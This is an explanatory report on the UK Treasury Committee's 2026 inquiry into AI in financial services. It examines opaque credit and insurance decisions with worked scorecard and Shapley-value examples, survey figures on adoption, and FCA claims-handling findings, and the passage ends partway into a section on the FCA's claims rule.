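# Consumer harms from AI in UK financial services: the Treasury Committee's January 2026 report

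## The committee's report and the four harms it lists

*Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, examines how the use of AI by British banks, insurers and investment firms affects customers and the financial system. The committee is a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and associated public bodies, including the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat consumers. It concluded that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA had taken a "wait and see" approach to AI and so exposed the public to potentially serious harm. It named four harms to consumers: opaque credit and insurance decisions, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, misleading advice from chatbots, and more fraud. Its requests included practical guidance for firms from the FCA by the end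 of 2026.

Parliament's website lists the report as published at 00:01 on 20 January 2026, but the report's front page is dated 22 January, so citations with either date refer to the same document.

The committee has no power to impose legal obligations, as the law firm HFW notes in *AI in financial services*, but it can apply pressure and expect a public reply. The Bank of England replied on 16 March 2026, and the committee published the official responses on 16 April, according to its inquiry page, *AI in financial services* (2025).

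### How the inquiry ran

The committee opened its inquiry on 3 February 2025 with a call for evidence. It received 84 written submissions and correspondence from six major AI and cloud providers, according to *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) on the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow. The committee had written to the providers on 17 September 2025 and published their answers on 9 October. In the following weeks it also exchanged letters with the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, the minister responsible for financial services.

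The committee held four oral sessions. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) for 7 May records the first, where the witnesses came from trade associations: the Association of British Insurers, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, and UK Finance, which represents the banks. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) for 15 October lists the witnesses from the regulators: Jessica Rusu and David Geale of the FCA, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England, and Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee.

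The associations represent firms that use AI, and the regulators were answering for their own record, so both groups had a position to defend. Written submissions come from whoever chooses to write. An inquiry like this is good at identifying concerns, but counting how many borrowers a lender has turned down without a usable reason requires data from the lenders.

### The four harms as the committee put them

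The list is in paragraph 7 of the report. The committee introduces it with the words "We heard" and gives each harm a single sentence. In substance, the four are:

1. AI-driven decisions in credit and insurance lack transparency.
2. AI decision-making in finance threatens disadvantaged consumers with exclusion.
3. AI search engines such as ChatGPT offer unregulated financial advice, which can mislead the people who rely on it.
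4. AI may increase fraud.

Select committees use the phrase "we heard" for testimony they think is worth passing on, which is weaker than a finding. The committee did not estimate the scale of any of the four harms, either as a number of customers or as a sum of money. On fraud, it said only that AI "may" increase it, which commits the committee to very little because the same is true of almost any new communication technology.

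The word "insurance" is also imprecise. An insurer's decisions about a customer include whether to offer cover, what to charge and whether to pay a claim, and the list does not separate them. Claims come up separately, in the committee's publicity. Professional Paraplanner's *Government failure to manage AI risks exposes UK to ‘serious harm’* (2026) follows that publicity in giving insurance processing as an example of a core service that firms deliver with AI. MoneyAge's *Treasury Committee warns current approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’* has a near-identical sentence about credit assessment. These examples show where firms use AI, but they are not evidence that it left any customer worse off.

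The coverage left out some of this caution. The technology-law society SCL, in *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026), kept the word "potential" but did not say that the list was a summary of testimony. The news site TechRepublic, in *UK Financial Regulators Criticised for Hands-Off AI Approach* (2026), said that AI "decides who gets a loan", which is a stronger claim than the survey evidence available to the committee supports. In the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI, but fully autonomous decision-making in only 2%. Human sign-off can be a formality, and these percentages do not show how often it is.

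The committee accepted that AI could benefit consumers. Its chair, Dame Meg Hillier, called firms "understandably eager" to use it in a sector that competes globally, in a statement that the law firm Burges Salmon reproduced in *Hot off the press*. The report also covers financial stability, and Hillier said she did not feel confident that the financial system could cope with a major AI-related incident.

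In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and FCA, firms rated AI's current benefits highest in data analysis, cybersecurity, and combating fraud and money laundering. AI can therefore help prevent fraud as well as increase it, and a third of respondents were already using it to detect fraud. Firms expected the benefits to operational efficiency, productivity and costs to grow fastest over the next three years. Those gains go first to the firms, and how much of them reaches customers depends on competition and on what the regulator requires.

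### How many firms use AI

The committee relied on a figure of 75% of firms to show how widely AI was used, which its publicity changed to "more than 75%". The figure comes from a survey with 118 responses that the Bank of England and FCA published on 21 November 2024, fourteen months before the committee's report. Reported use was highest among insurers (95%) and international banks (94%), but only 19 insurers and 18 international banks responded, so all but one firm in each group reported using AI.

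The sample also leaned heavily towards banks, which raises the total. For comparison, the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy. The two figures are compatible because the department's category includes estate agents as well as banks, and larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. The 75% figure describes the kind of firm that answers a regulator's questionnaire about AI. Since those firms include many of the large banks and insurers, it may still be the better guide to what an ordinary customer meets.

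The Bank of England and FCA published a newer survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026, nine months after the committee reported. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, according to *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), by the technology news site DIGIT. The table compares the main results with those of the earlier surveys and includes further 2026 figures from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

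| Survey result | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | – | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of AI systems that firms rate high materiality | – | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |

The rise from 75% to 86% probably reflects some growth, but the regulators cautioned that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit direct comparison. Participation was also voluntary, as Berchem (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* while the survey was open. Firms with something to report on AI have more reason to respond.

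"Using AI" covers several kinds of system. In 2024 the most common type of model was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees into one prediction, at 32% of reported uses. Foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, made up 17%. By 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. The categories differ a little, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Much of the use did not involve customers directly. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of all systems in 2026, and Wraight reports that no other area exceeded 11%. The ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of all systems, while almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer.

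The results on what firms let AI systems do are more telling for consumers. In a longer version of the 2026 survey, 105 firms answered questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. DIGIT reports that 16% used agents for automated communication with customers, rising to 34% with planned uses included. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

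The fall in the share of systems rated "high materiality", from 16% to 7%, is less reassuring than it seems, because the number of these systems rose while the total grew faster. Firms also do the rating themselves. In 2024 the regulators defined materiality by factors such as the sums at stake, the number of customers a model applies to, its importance to business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. A model that wrongly refuses a few hundred people a loan could score low on all of these.

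Firms often buy the AI systems they rate as most important, and they understand bought systems less well than those they build. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. This matters for the complaint about transparency, because a lender that does not know how a supplier's model works will struggle to explain a decision to a borrower.

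### The regulators and the main regimes

The UK has no AI-specific regulation for financial firms. The FCA holds that its existing rules can cover AI, as the law firm Linklaters explained in *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. Any protection for customers therefore comes from general rules and institutions, most of which predate the current wave of AI.

The FCA is the regulator responsible for consumer protection, market integrity and competition in financial services. It authorises and supervises firms, writes rules for them and can fine them. The Bank of England is responsible for the stability of the financial system and, through its Prudential Regulation Authority, the soundness of banks and insurers. Most of the consumer questions are for the FCA because a financially sound bank can still treat its borrowers badly.

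**The Consumer Duty** is a set of FCA rules, in force since July 2023, that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The rules apply to outcomes whatever technology a firm uses, so they cover decisions made by a model as well as those made by a clerk. They leave firms to work out what a particular model must do to deliver a good outcome.

**The Senior Managers Regime** (in full, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime) makes named individuals answerable for their firm's conduct. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong in an area the statement covers, the regulator can ask whether the manager took reasonable steps to prevent it.

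The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not. Lending to consumers, selling insurance and giving personal investment advice as a business are generally inside it. Of the four harms the committee lists, opaque decisions and exclusion arise within authorised firms, where the FCA has its full powers. The third item includes the word "unregulated" because a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is not run by an authorised financial firm. Fraudsters do not seek authorisation, so the FCA can act against their frauds mainly through the banks and payment firms that carry the money.

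**The Financial Ombudsman Service** decides individual consumers' complaints against financial firms for free. The customer complains to the firm first and can go to the ombudsman if the firm's answer is unsatisfactory or does not come in time. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and the decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The service acts only when somebody complains, and a customer who never learns that a model set the price, or that other people got a better price, has little reason to complain.

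### Rules, guidance and examples of good practice

The committee complained that firms must work out for themselves how general requirements apply to AI. Whether a new FCA document saves them that work depends partly on what kind of document it is.

The FCA makes binding rules under powers from Parliament, and it can punish a firm that breaks one. Formal guidance is the FCA's published view of how a rule applies. It is not binding, so a firm may comply with the rule in some other way, but the FCA will generally treat a firm that followed the guidance, in the circumstances the guidance addresses, as having complied with the rule. An example of good practice describes something the FCA has seen a firm do and thinks well of. On its own, it adds no obligation, and copying it does not give a firm the same assurance as following formal guidance.

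Suppose an insurer handles claims through a chatbot. A rule might require the insurer to give customers the support they need. Guidance might state that a chatbot fails this requirement for customers in distress if they can't reach a person through it. An example of good practice would describe one insurer that passes the conversation to a member of staff after two failed answers, and other insurers would decide for themselves whether two is the right number.

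On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, which draws on its supervisory work, its contacts with industry and its testing schemes for firms. The FCA lists it on its website under "Good and poor practice".

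## Credit decisions that borrowers cannot have explained

The committee complains that AI-driven credit decisions lack transparency. Whether AI is to blame depends on where the reason for a refusal is lost, and the type of model makes no difference at several of the points where this can happen.

### From application to refusal

When someone applies for a £5,000 loan, the lender first collects their income and housing costs from the application form, their past borrowing from a credit reference agency (a company that keeps records of people's debts and repayments), and sometimes transactions from their bank account. If the agency has filed a stranger's unpaid debt under the applicant's name, the lender can reach the wrong decision even when every later step works as designed. The applicant could spot the mistake at once, but only if they saw the record.

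The lender then turns the raw data into features, the numbers that go into the model. Two years of card statements might become one number, the share of the credit limit in use on a given day. A person who clears the card every month can have the same number as one who never does, so nobody looking at the feature later can tell them apart.

The model uses the features to estimate risk, typically the probability that the borrower will miss a payment within a year or so. A simple model adds up points for each feature. A complex one can combine features so that no feature has its own number of points, which is usually what people mean when they call AI a "black box".

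Next the lender applies a cut-off and sets a price. An applicant with a 7% risk of default might be approved in March and refused in June because the lender has become more cautious, and no analysis of the applicant's features will reveal that reason. Lenders also have rules, such as a minimum income, that can decide an application whatever the model's estimate. A high price is harder to question than a refusal, since borrowers rarely know what rate they would have got with a slightly different history.

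Finally, the lender gives the applicant a reason. A stock phrase such as "information held on your credit file" may be accurate, but it could refer to a missed payment, another person's debt listed by mistake, or a balance that happened to be high on the day it was recorded.

### Complexity, secrecy and non-disclosure

People who call a credit decision opaque can mean that the model is too complex to understand. Even if a lender handed over all of a model's several hundred decision trees, neither the applicant nor most of the lender's staff would understand the decision any better.

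They can also mean that the lender keeps the model secret, to protect it from competitors or to stop applicants gaming it. A secret scorecard with three features is as opaque to the applicant as a neural network. UK Finance (2025) complained to the committee that model developers can also be reluctant to give firms all the information they want on design and training, though it accepted that developers have intellectual property to protect.

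An applicant may never learn that AI played any part in a credit decision, and so have no reason to ask about it. The lender may not know either. UK Finance raised the possibility of a supplier building a model into a product without fully disclosing it.

Most technical work on explainability deals only with the complexity of models, so it doesn't help an applicant whose lender understands the model but prefers not to discuss it. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the Treasury Committee on 24 June 2025 that the idea of the black-box model was "a little overdone", because connecting well-understood components can produce a system that nobody understands. He was talking about market crashes, but the point also applies to lending. A refusal can depend on a credit reference agency's data, a supplier's fraud check, the lender's own model and a cut-off that a committee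 set, with a different person responsible for each.

### A scorecard with clear reasons

The traditional credit model is an additive scorecard. It gives the log-odds of repayment, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance that the borrower repays divided by the chance that the borrower does not. Higher is safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender uses three features:

log-odds = 2.0 + 0.4 × income (in units of £10,000) − 0.9 (if more than half the card limit is in use) − 1.2 (if there was a missed payment in the past year)

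The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 2.5, which corresponds to a default risk of about 7.6% or less. An applicant earning £30,000, with high card use and a missed payment, scores 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.9 − 1.2 = 1.1. That score corresponds to a default risk of about 25%, so the lender refuses the application.

The lender can find the reasons by comparing this applicant with a typical successful one, who earns £40,000, has low card use and has missed no payments. The typical applicant scores 3.6, so the gap is 2.5. The missed payment accounts for 1.2 of it, card use for 0.9 and the lower income for 0.4. These amounts add up exactly to the gap, and the order of calculation doesn't change them. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that the missed payment counted most.

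Now suppose the lender finds that high card use and a missed payment each add little risk alone but a lot together. It replaces the two penalties with deductions of 0.3 for high card use, 0.6 for a missed payment, and a further 1.2 for having both. Statisticians call that last term an interaction. The applicant's total deduction is still 2.1 and the score is still 1.1, but each factor's share of the deduction now depends on which is added first. Starting from the typical applicant, adding high card use first lowers the score by 0.3, and the missed payment then lowers it by 1.8. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers it by 0.6 and high card use by 1.5. Either one can appear to be the main reason for the refusal, and the model provides no way to decide which it was.

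This model has only four terms. The ambiguity comes from the interaction, so it would remain even if the lender published everything. Complex models make the ambiguity worse because they contain many interactions that nobody deliberately included.

### Two ways to explain the same refusal

Shapley values are one way to divide responsibility for a credit score among the applicant's features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game. For a credit score, the method starts with a reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's features one at a time and records how much each swap changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature. In the example, card use gets 0.9, the average of 0.3 and 1.5, and the missed payment gets 1.2, the average of 1.8 and 0.6. Income gets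 0.4 because it changes the score by that amount in every order.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to acceptance. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford who has proposed wider use of the method, gave the Treasury Committee the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £40,000 but would have got it on £50,000.

The Shapley values for the model with the interaction (0.4, 0.9 and 1.2) are the same as the contributions in the original scorecard. An applicant who received only these figures could not tell which model had produced them, but the right advice depends on the model, as the scores for people earning £30,000 show.

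| Applicant earning £30,000 | Additive scorecard | Model with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use, no missed payment | 3.2, accept | 3.2, accept |
| High card use only | 2.3, refuse | 2.9, accept |
| Missed payment only | 2.0, refuse | 2.6, accept |
| Both | 1.1, refuse | 1.1, refuse |

Under the model with the interaction, the refused applicant could get the loan just by paying down the card, which would raise the score to 2.6. Under the scorecard, paying down the card would raise the score only to 2.0, so the applicant would also have to wait until the missed payment was more than a year old. The Shapley values rank the missed payment first in both cases, although it is the only factor the applicant cannot undo.

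Counterfactuals can mislead in the other direction. Under both models it is true that the applicant "would have been accepted with an income of £65,000". Wachter said that the customer and the bank can learn from her own example that income was the issue, but that goes too far. In the worked example, income accounts for the smallest part of the gap, although a large enough rise would have outweighed everything else. A counterfactual identifies a change that would have been enough, and there are usually several. The lender chooses which one to give, and could pick the one least embarrassing to itself.

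Neither kind of explanation is fully stable. Shapley values depend on the reference applicant. If the lender using the model with the interaction compares the applicant with someone who also missed a payment, the value for the missed payment drops to zero and the value for card use rises to 1.5. The number of orders also grows from six with three features to more than 10^32 with thirty, so software uses shortcuts, and those that rely on random sampling can give slightly different figures on each run. Counterfactuals depend on the cut-off. If an applicant pays down the card to reach the required 2.6, but the lender raises the cut-off to 2.7 before they reapply, they will be refused again even though the advice was correct when they received it.

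### What the committee heard

The committee based its claim about opaque credit decisions partly on Wachter's answer to question 111. According to the Treasury Committee's transcript, Rachel Blake, an MP on the committee, cited a survey in which 46% of firms only partly understood their AI, and asked what would prevent a crash like that of 2008. Wachter answered that the risk was great because even the people who build these systems do not fully understand them, then discussed how chatbots produce convincing text. Her answer supports the general point that AI can be opaque, but she did not discuss borrowers.

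Her loan example, given in reply to the next question, illustrates a remedy rather than something that happened to a customer. Blake said that Google, IBM, Accenture and Microsoft had adopted counterfactual explanations, and asked what was holding other organisations back. Wachter was not sure. Lawrence thought that companies adopt them when it helps them keep customers. That may be part of the reason, since a lender has less to gain from satisfying someone it has just turned away.

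Galina Andreeva, who directs the Credit Research Centre at the University of Edinburgh, declined to recommend any single measure for everyone. She pointed to existing checks in credit risk, where independent teams challenge each internally developed model and test it against economic shocks. These checks are valuable for assessing whether a model predicts well across many borrowers, but a model can pass them even if nobody can explain its decision about one borrower.

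The written evidence from UK Finance is more useful, because a trade association has little reason to exaggerate its members' difficulties in explaining their decisions. It said that AI "continues to raise challenges" in giving people meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and in arranging human review. It expected the most trouble where the model is a black box, where the decision significantly affects the person, and where firms make decisions in real time or in large volumes. Online consumer lending can easily meet all these conditions. UK Finance also expected the challenges to grow as firms involve people less in decisions.

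It answered that some firms already use Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs for slightly altered versions of a single case. It did not say how many firms use them, or whether customers ever see the results. A data scientist can use Shapley values to debug a model without changing the rejection letter a customer receives.

The committee had good reason to think that lenders can find it hard to explain AI-driven decisions. But neither Wachter nor UK Finance gave it a documented case of a borrower who asked for a reason and could not get one, or an estimate of how often that happens.

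### How much UK lending uses complex models

The scale of the problem depends on how many lending decisions involve a model that is hard to read, which the available figures do not show. UK Finance said that its members use machine-learning models based on decision trees to help decide on approvals, prices and loan amounts, and that they were exploring wider uses in credit. That description could cover a single small tree, which is about the easiest kind of model to read, or a gradient boosting model, which combines hundreds of trees and is among the hardest. Gradient boosting was the most common method in the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, but that result covers every use of AI, from fraud detection to marketing, so it does not show how common the method is in lending.

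Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a worldwide industry figure of 54% for AI in credit risk modelling. The figure does not show how complex the models are or how many loans they decide.

Witnesses described a gradual change. Jana Mackintosh of UK Finance told the Treasury Committee on 7 May 2025 that firms had mainly adopted AI in well-understood areas, such as risk management and fraud detection, and in low-risk uses monitored by humans. Andreeva said that financial institutions had used predictive AI for decades, and that she was not aware of much use of generative AI in credit risk. An opaque credit decision in Britain is therefore more likely to involve a large set of decision trees than a system like ChatGPT. Some UK lenders clearly use such tree-based models, but the share of refusals these models account for is unknown.

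### Whether explanations help applicants

An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 8,860 UK adults. The paper, by four FCA staff and two University of Warwick academics, is an FCA research note and does not represent the regulator's official position.

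Each participant decided whether to accept or challenge the outcomes of five invented credit applications, earning money for every correct answer. The researchers built a simple decision tree from real credit files to predict missed payments over the following 12 months. Two of the five decisions were correct and three were mistaken refusals. In one refusal the algorithm had the wrong data about the applicant, in another it relied on a single feature, and in the third it left out relevant features, including an income of £280,000.

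The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four explanations. The baseline group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants, but nothing about how the algorithm used it. A second group saw only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and direction of effect. A third saw a combination of the two, and the fourth saw that combination plus the exact decision rule. The table gives the baseline group's result and each other group's difference from it in percentage points.

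| Outcome | All data (baseline) | Features used | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted missing features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

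People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were worse at catching its faults and more confident that they could. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the logic led participants to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule rather than whether the rule made sense. This is a hypothesis, since the trial could not test what people were thinking, but it fits the large drop in fault detection in the group that saw the exact rule.

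In the baseline group, 94% accepted the correct refusal, within about a point of the other groups, so the group did not do better just by challenging everything. A more serious objection is that one refusal the study counted as a mistake may have been reasonable. That refusal relied on one feature and involved an applicant with an income of £180,000 and a record of debt collection. Belton and colleagues classed it as wrong because they predicted that the applicant would keep up the payments, but a cautious lender might well refuse such a person, and they acknowledge that real lenders consider more than the risk of missed payments.

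Every group in the trial received an explanation, so the trial cannot show whether explaining a decision is better than saying nothing. It presented everything in tables, and did not test counterfactuals or the charts that usually accompany Shapley values. Participants were also judging imaginary applications in return for small rewards, while someone who has just been refused a car loan may read more carefully or give up sooner.

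Even so, one result should carry over to real lending. More than nine in ten people in every group spotted the wrong data, which was the only mistake they could check against the applicant's profile. Showing refused applicants the data behind the decision would let them catch this sort of error, and lenders can do that without explaining the model. The results on confidence are also a reason not to judge explanations by asking customers whether they liked them.

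### Whether simple models would do

If complexity is the problem, lenders could return to models that people can understand. Wachter raised this option with the Treasury Committee, asking whether more explainable models could deliver the same results as systems that nobody fully understands. She said the work to find out "has not really been done". UK Finance says machine learning can identify risk better than traditional credit scores and help lenders serve people with limited credit histories. This claim is in its members' interests, but it is not implausible.

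The worked example shows how both sides could be right. If the interaction is real, the original scorecard turns down people earning £30,000 who have only one of the two warning signs, although they are acceptable risks, so the more complex model is better for them. But the lender could keep an additive scorecard and change the penalties to 0.5 for high card use and 0.6 for a missed payment. At an income of £30,000, the revised scorecard would make the same decision as the interaction model in all four cases. A lender only needs each score to fall on the right side of the cut-off, which is one reason simple models can often perform about as well as complex ones.

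The two models' decisions differ at higher incomes. The revised scorecard accepts people with both warning signs once they earn £40,000, while the interaction model requires £65,000. At £40,000, the scorecard estimates their default risk at 7.6%, but the true figure is about 18%. The lender's losses and the number of people left with loans they cannot repay depend on how many applicants with both warning signs earn between £40,000 and £65,000. Only lenders' own data can show this, and the number may differ between mortgages and credit cards.

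A lender could also add the interaction to the scorecard as an extra line, which would keep the model readable with no loss of accuracy. This works well for a few important interactions but badly for hundreds. The lender's staff, an ombudsman or a regulator could then check the model much more easily, but applicants would gain less. In the trial by Belton and colleagues, the algorithm was already a simple decision tree, and the people who could read its exact rule were the worst at seeing when the rule was wrong.

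## Insurance prices and claims decided with AI

Opaque claims decisions are a different problem from opaque prices, which customers can at least compare before they buy. Someone whose kitchen has flooded can claim only from the insurer they have already paid, whereas a borrower refused by one lender can try another. The insurance contract also entitles the customer to a fair decision.

### From the first call to the payment

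A claim starts when the customer notifies the insurer of a loss by phone, app or web form. Software can check that the policy was in force and ask for missing details. It can then extract the date and amount from an invoice, or list the damaged parts shown in a photograph of a dented car. If it misreads the date, an insured loss can appear to have happened before the policy began.

Triage sorts claims by the attention they need. A claim for a cracked phone screen might go straight to payment, and one for a house fire to a specialist. A fraud score estimates how likely a claim is to be false, and a high score may lead to an investigation. Valuation estimates the cost of the loss, often using a database of repair costs or car prices. The insurer then pays, refuses, or refers the claim to a member of staff.

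How often a person, rather than software, decides a claim depends heavily on the limits the insurer sets. If one insurer lets software settle claims of up to £200 and another allows up to £1,000, their staff will see very different numbers of claims, even if both use the same software.

### How much UK insurers automate

The consultancy Forvis Mazars' *Artificial intelligence in the insurance sector* describes AI as becoming part of every stage of insurance, from underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) to claims handling and fraud detection. This description doesn't show how many claims are decided by software. According to Insurance Age's *FCA review finds ‘already consumer appetite for the use of agentic AI’*, the FCA-commissioned Mills Review of July 2026 listed claims triage among AI's potential effects on the market. Its inclusion as a potential effect suggests that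 automated triage is not yet universal.

The Treasury Committee questioned David Otudeko, director of regulation at the Association of British Insurers (ABI), on 7 May 2025. According to the transcript, he said that the 95% of insurers using AI were mostly using established predictive models, primarily to analyse data, and that the industry was adopting generative AI gradually. He was confident that directors understood the technology already in use. He gave no figures for automated claims, and the committee did not ask for any.

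John Grady, an MP on the committee, asked how insurers test whether a model's outputs, such as the premium for someone with a mental health condition, are fair. Otudeko replied that there would "always be a human being at some point" checking the outputs, and that good model risk management includes validation. Both statements could be true of an insurer whose staff test the model every quarter but never look at an individual claim. He also said that an insurer making major use of AI should tell the regulator and could describe it in its public report on its finances, but neither step would help a customer understand why a particular payment was so low.

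The Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey found that few financial firms used AI agents to approve outcomes for customers, but an insurer can settle a claim automatically with a fixed rule instead of an agent.

The best UK evidence on standardised decisions concerns how insurers value cars. The FCA's *Findings of multi-firm review into insurers' valuation of vehicles* (2024) reports a survey of 12 insurers with about 70% of the market. All of them took an indicative value from trade price guides, and most then reduced it for the car's condition before the accident. A computer can do both steps without AI in the modern sense.

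### How insurers set a premium

To price a policy, an insurer estimates how likely a claim is and how much it would cost. If a household has a 4% chance of claiming in a year and the average claim costs £3,000, the expected cost is £120. The insurer then adds its expenses and a profit margin. Machine learning can refine both estimates by finding patterns in many details about the customer and the property. A website can then produce a quote in seconds, while staff set the model's limits and handle unusual cases.

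More data can make the estimates more personal. Bobby Dean, another MP on the committee, asked Otudeko about pricing based on local speed limits or the health data on a customer's phone. Otudeko said insurers would need explicit consent to use the health data, and that the technology was still too expensive to bring premiums down soon.

Insurers can also charge more to customers who are unlikely to shop around. FCA reforms restricted one form of this, charging loyal customers more at renewal than new customers. The FCA's *Premium hikes driven by claims costs* says the reforms worked in both motor and home insurance.

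Customers can't see these calculations, but they can compare the prices they are quoted. Chris Bose, the ABI's director of general insurance, estimated from memory at a House of Lords committee hearing on 24 June 2026 that 35% to 50% of people buying home or travel insurance use a price comparison website (Financial Services Regulation Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). Comparison does little for people who get a high quote everywhere, but their problem is being priced out of cover more than being unable to see how the price was set.

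At the same session Lord Eatwell argued that if insurers turn down about 30% of home claims, the refusals must be part of their business plan. Bose denied this and said insurers price on risk. Both could be right, because a pricing model estimates the cost of risk partly from what insurers have paid in the past, so refusals lower the estimate even if nobody sets a target for them. Automated valuations that were too low would have the same effect. Insurers competing for business might then pass some of the saving on to all customers as lower premiums, so underpayment wouldn't necessarily show up as unusual profits.

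### Delays and low offers

A fraud score can harm an honest claimant even if the insurer does not refuse the claim. In a hypothetical example, 20 in every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 16 fraudulent claims and 49 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged claims would be honest.

The model is still useful, because the insurer can investigate 65 claims instead of 1,000. But the 49 honest claimants have to wait, and the insurer may tell them only that it is still making enquiries. They can complain about the delay, but they can't correct an error in their score because the insurer keeps it secret to avoid helping fraudsters.

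The example of hidden fraud scoring raised at the May 2025 hearing came from the Dutch tax authority. Yuan Yang, an MP on the committee, described how the authority had used AI to detect fraud and wrongly accused many families. Journalists exposed the model about six years after it was introduced. A tax authority has far more power over people than an insurer does, but the case shows how long errors of this kind can stay hidden.

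A low valuation is even harder to notice because the customer is being offered money. The 2024 vehicle review found that some insurers' average settlements were below the guide prices. Most insurers deducted 20% (£1,600 on an £8,000 car) if the car had been written off before, even where the earlier damage was not structural and might have had less effect on the car's value. Some insurers made low first offers and raised them when a customer objected, even without new information. The FCA thought this could be unfair because the amount people received depended largely on their willingness to argue.

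In September 2025 the FCA announced that an estimated 270,000 motorists would receive £200m, about £740 each, because insurers had underpaid claims for stolen or written-off vehicles. In some cases insurers had made automatic deductions for damage they assumed the car already had, which penalised careful drivers in particular. Insurers had paid £129m of this by then.

This is strong evidence of harm from standardised claims decisions, but the FCA did not say that AI was involved. The deductions did not require a complex model. A driver could have understood "we take off a fixed amount for scratches", so the methods for explaining complex credit models would not have helped.

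### Home and travel claims

The FCA's *Home and travel claims handling arrangements* (2025) reviews 15 home and 8 travel insurers. The home insurers received 118,890 storm claims in 2024. They paid 32% and rejected 49%, and customers dropped the other 19%. The FCA was concerned by the low success rate, although it found that most unsuccessful claims had failed for valid reasons under the policy terms.

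One insurer in the review lowered the wind speed it required for a storm claim, so that it would not unfairly rule customers out on a reading alone. An insurer could easily automate such a threshold, but if the threshold were too high or the weather data wrong, the same error would affect every house in the area.

Several other findings would matter more if insurers automated more of their work. All 23 outsourced some part of claims handling, and five had limited control over the outsourced work or material weaknesses in overseeing it. Eleven lacked adequate data on what happened to vulnerable customers. Without that data, an insurer will have no baseline for judging whether software treats these customers better or worse than people do.

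Neither the review's figures nor those Bose gave the Lords committee in June 2026 separate claims decided by software from those decided by staff. Bose said that insurers accept about 99% of motor claims and 70% of property claims, but cautioned that some may count a customer's query about cover as a rejected claim. He also said that complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service had fallen, but did not say by how much.

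Satisfaction surveys can also miss hidden errors. Jones (2025), in *FCA expands insurance work in response to super complaint*, reports that 79% of claimants are satisfied with how the insurer handled their claim, but that figure could include drivers who never learned of an unfair deduction.

The FCA followed up its review by opening two enforcement cases, stopping one firm from trading until it fixed its problems and launching three independent reviews, according to Insurance Post. The consultancy Deloitte reports that more than ten insurers had to review their claims handling in early 2026. By May the FCA was still investigating why insurers accepted fewer claims on some products, according to Insurance Post's *FCA outlines how insurers must up their claims game*. Actuarial Post's *Insurance firms called on to improve claims handling* reports that in November the FCA and the ombudsman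 jointly set out what insurers should focus on to handle claims promptly, clearly and fairly.

RegTech Analyst's *How the FCA’s 2026 rules affect AI and communications* says the FCA planned to evaluate insurers' use of AI in underwriting, claims and customer service during 2026 and publish its findings.

None of this evidence identifies a UK customer whose claim an AI system wrongly refused, delayed or undervalued. Wachter's answer about black-box models, which the committee cited on both insurance and credit, did not cover claims. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that customers are safe, because claimants may not know software was involved.

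### A water-damage claim under the FCA's rule

The main rule on claims, in the FCA's *ICOBS 8.1 Insurers*, applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision. It requires an insurer to:

1. handle claims promptly and fairly;
2. give customers reasonable help with claiming and keep them informed of progress;
3. avoid rejecting claims unreasonably; and
4. pay promptly once the two sides have agreed terms.

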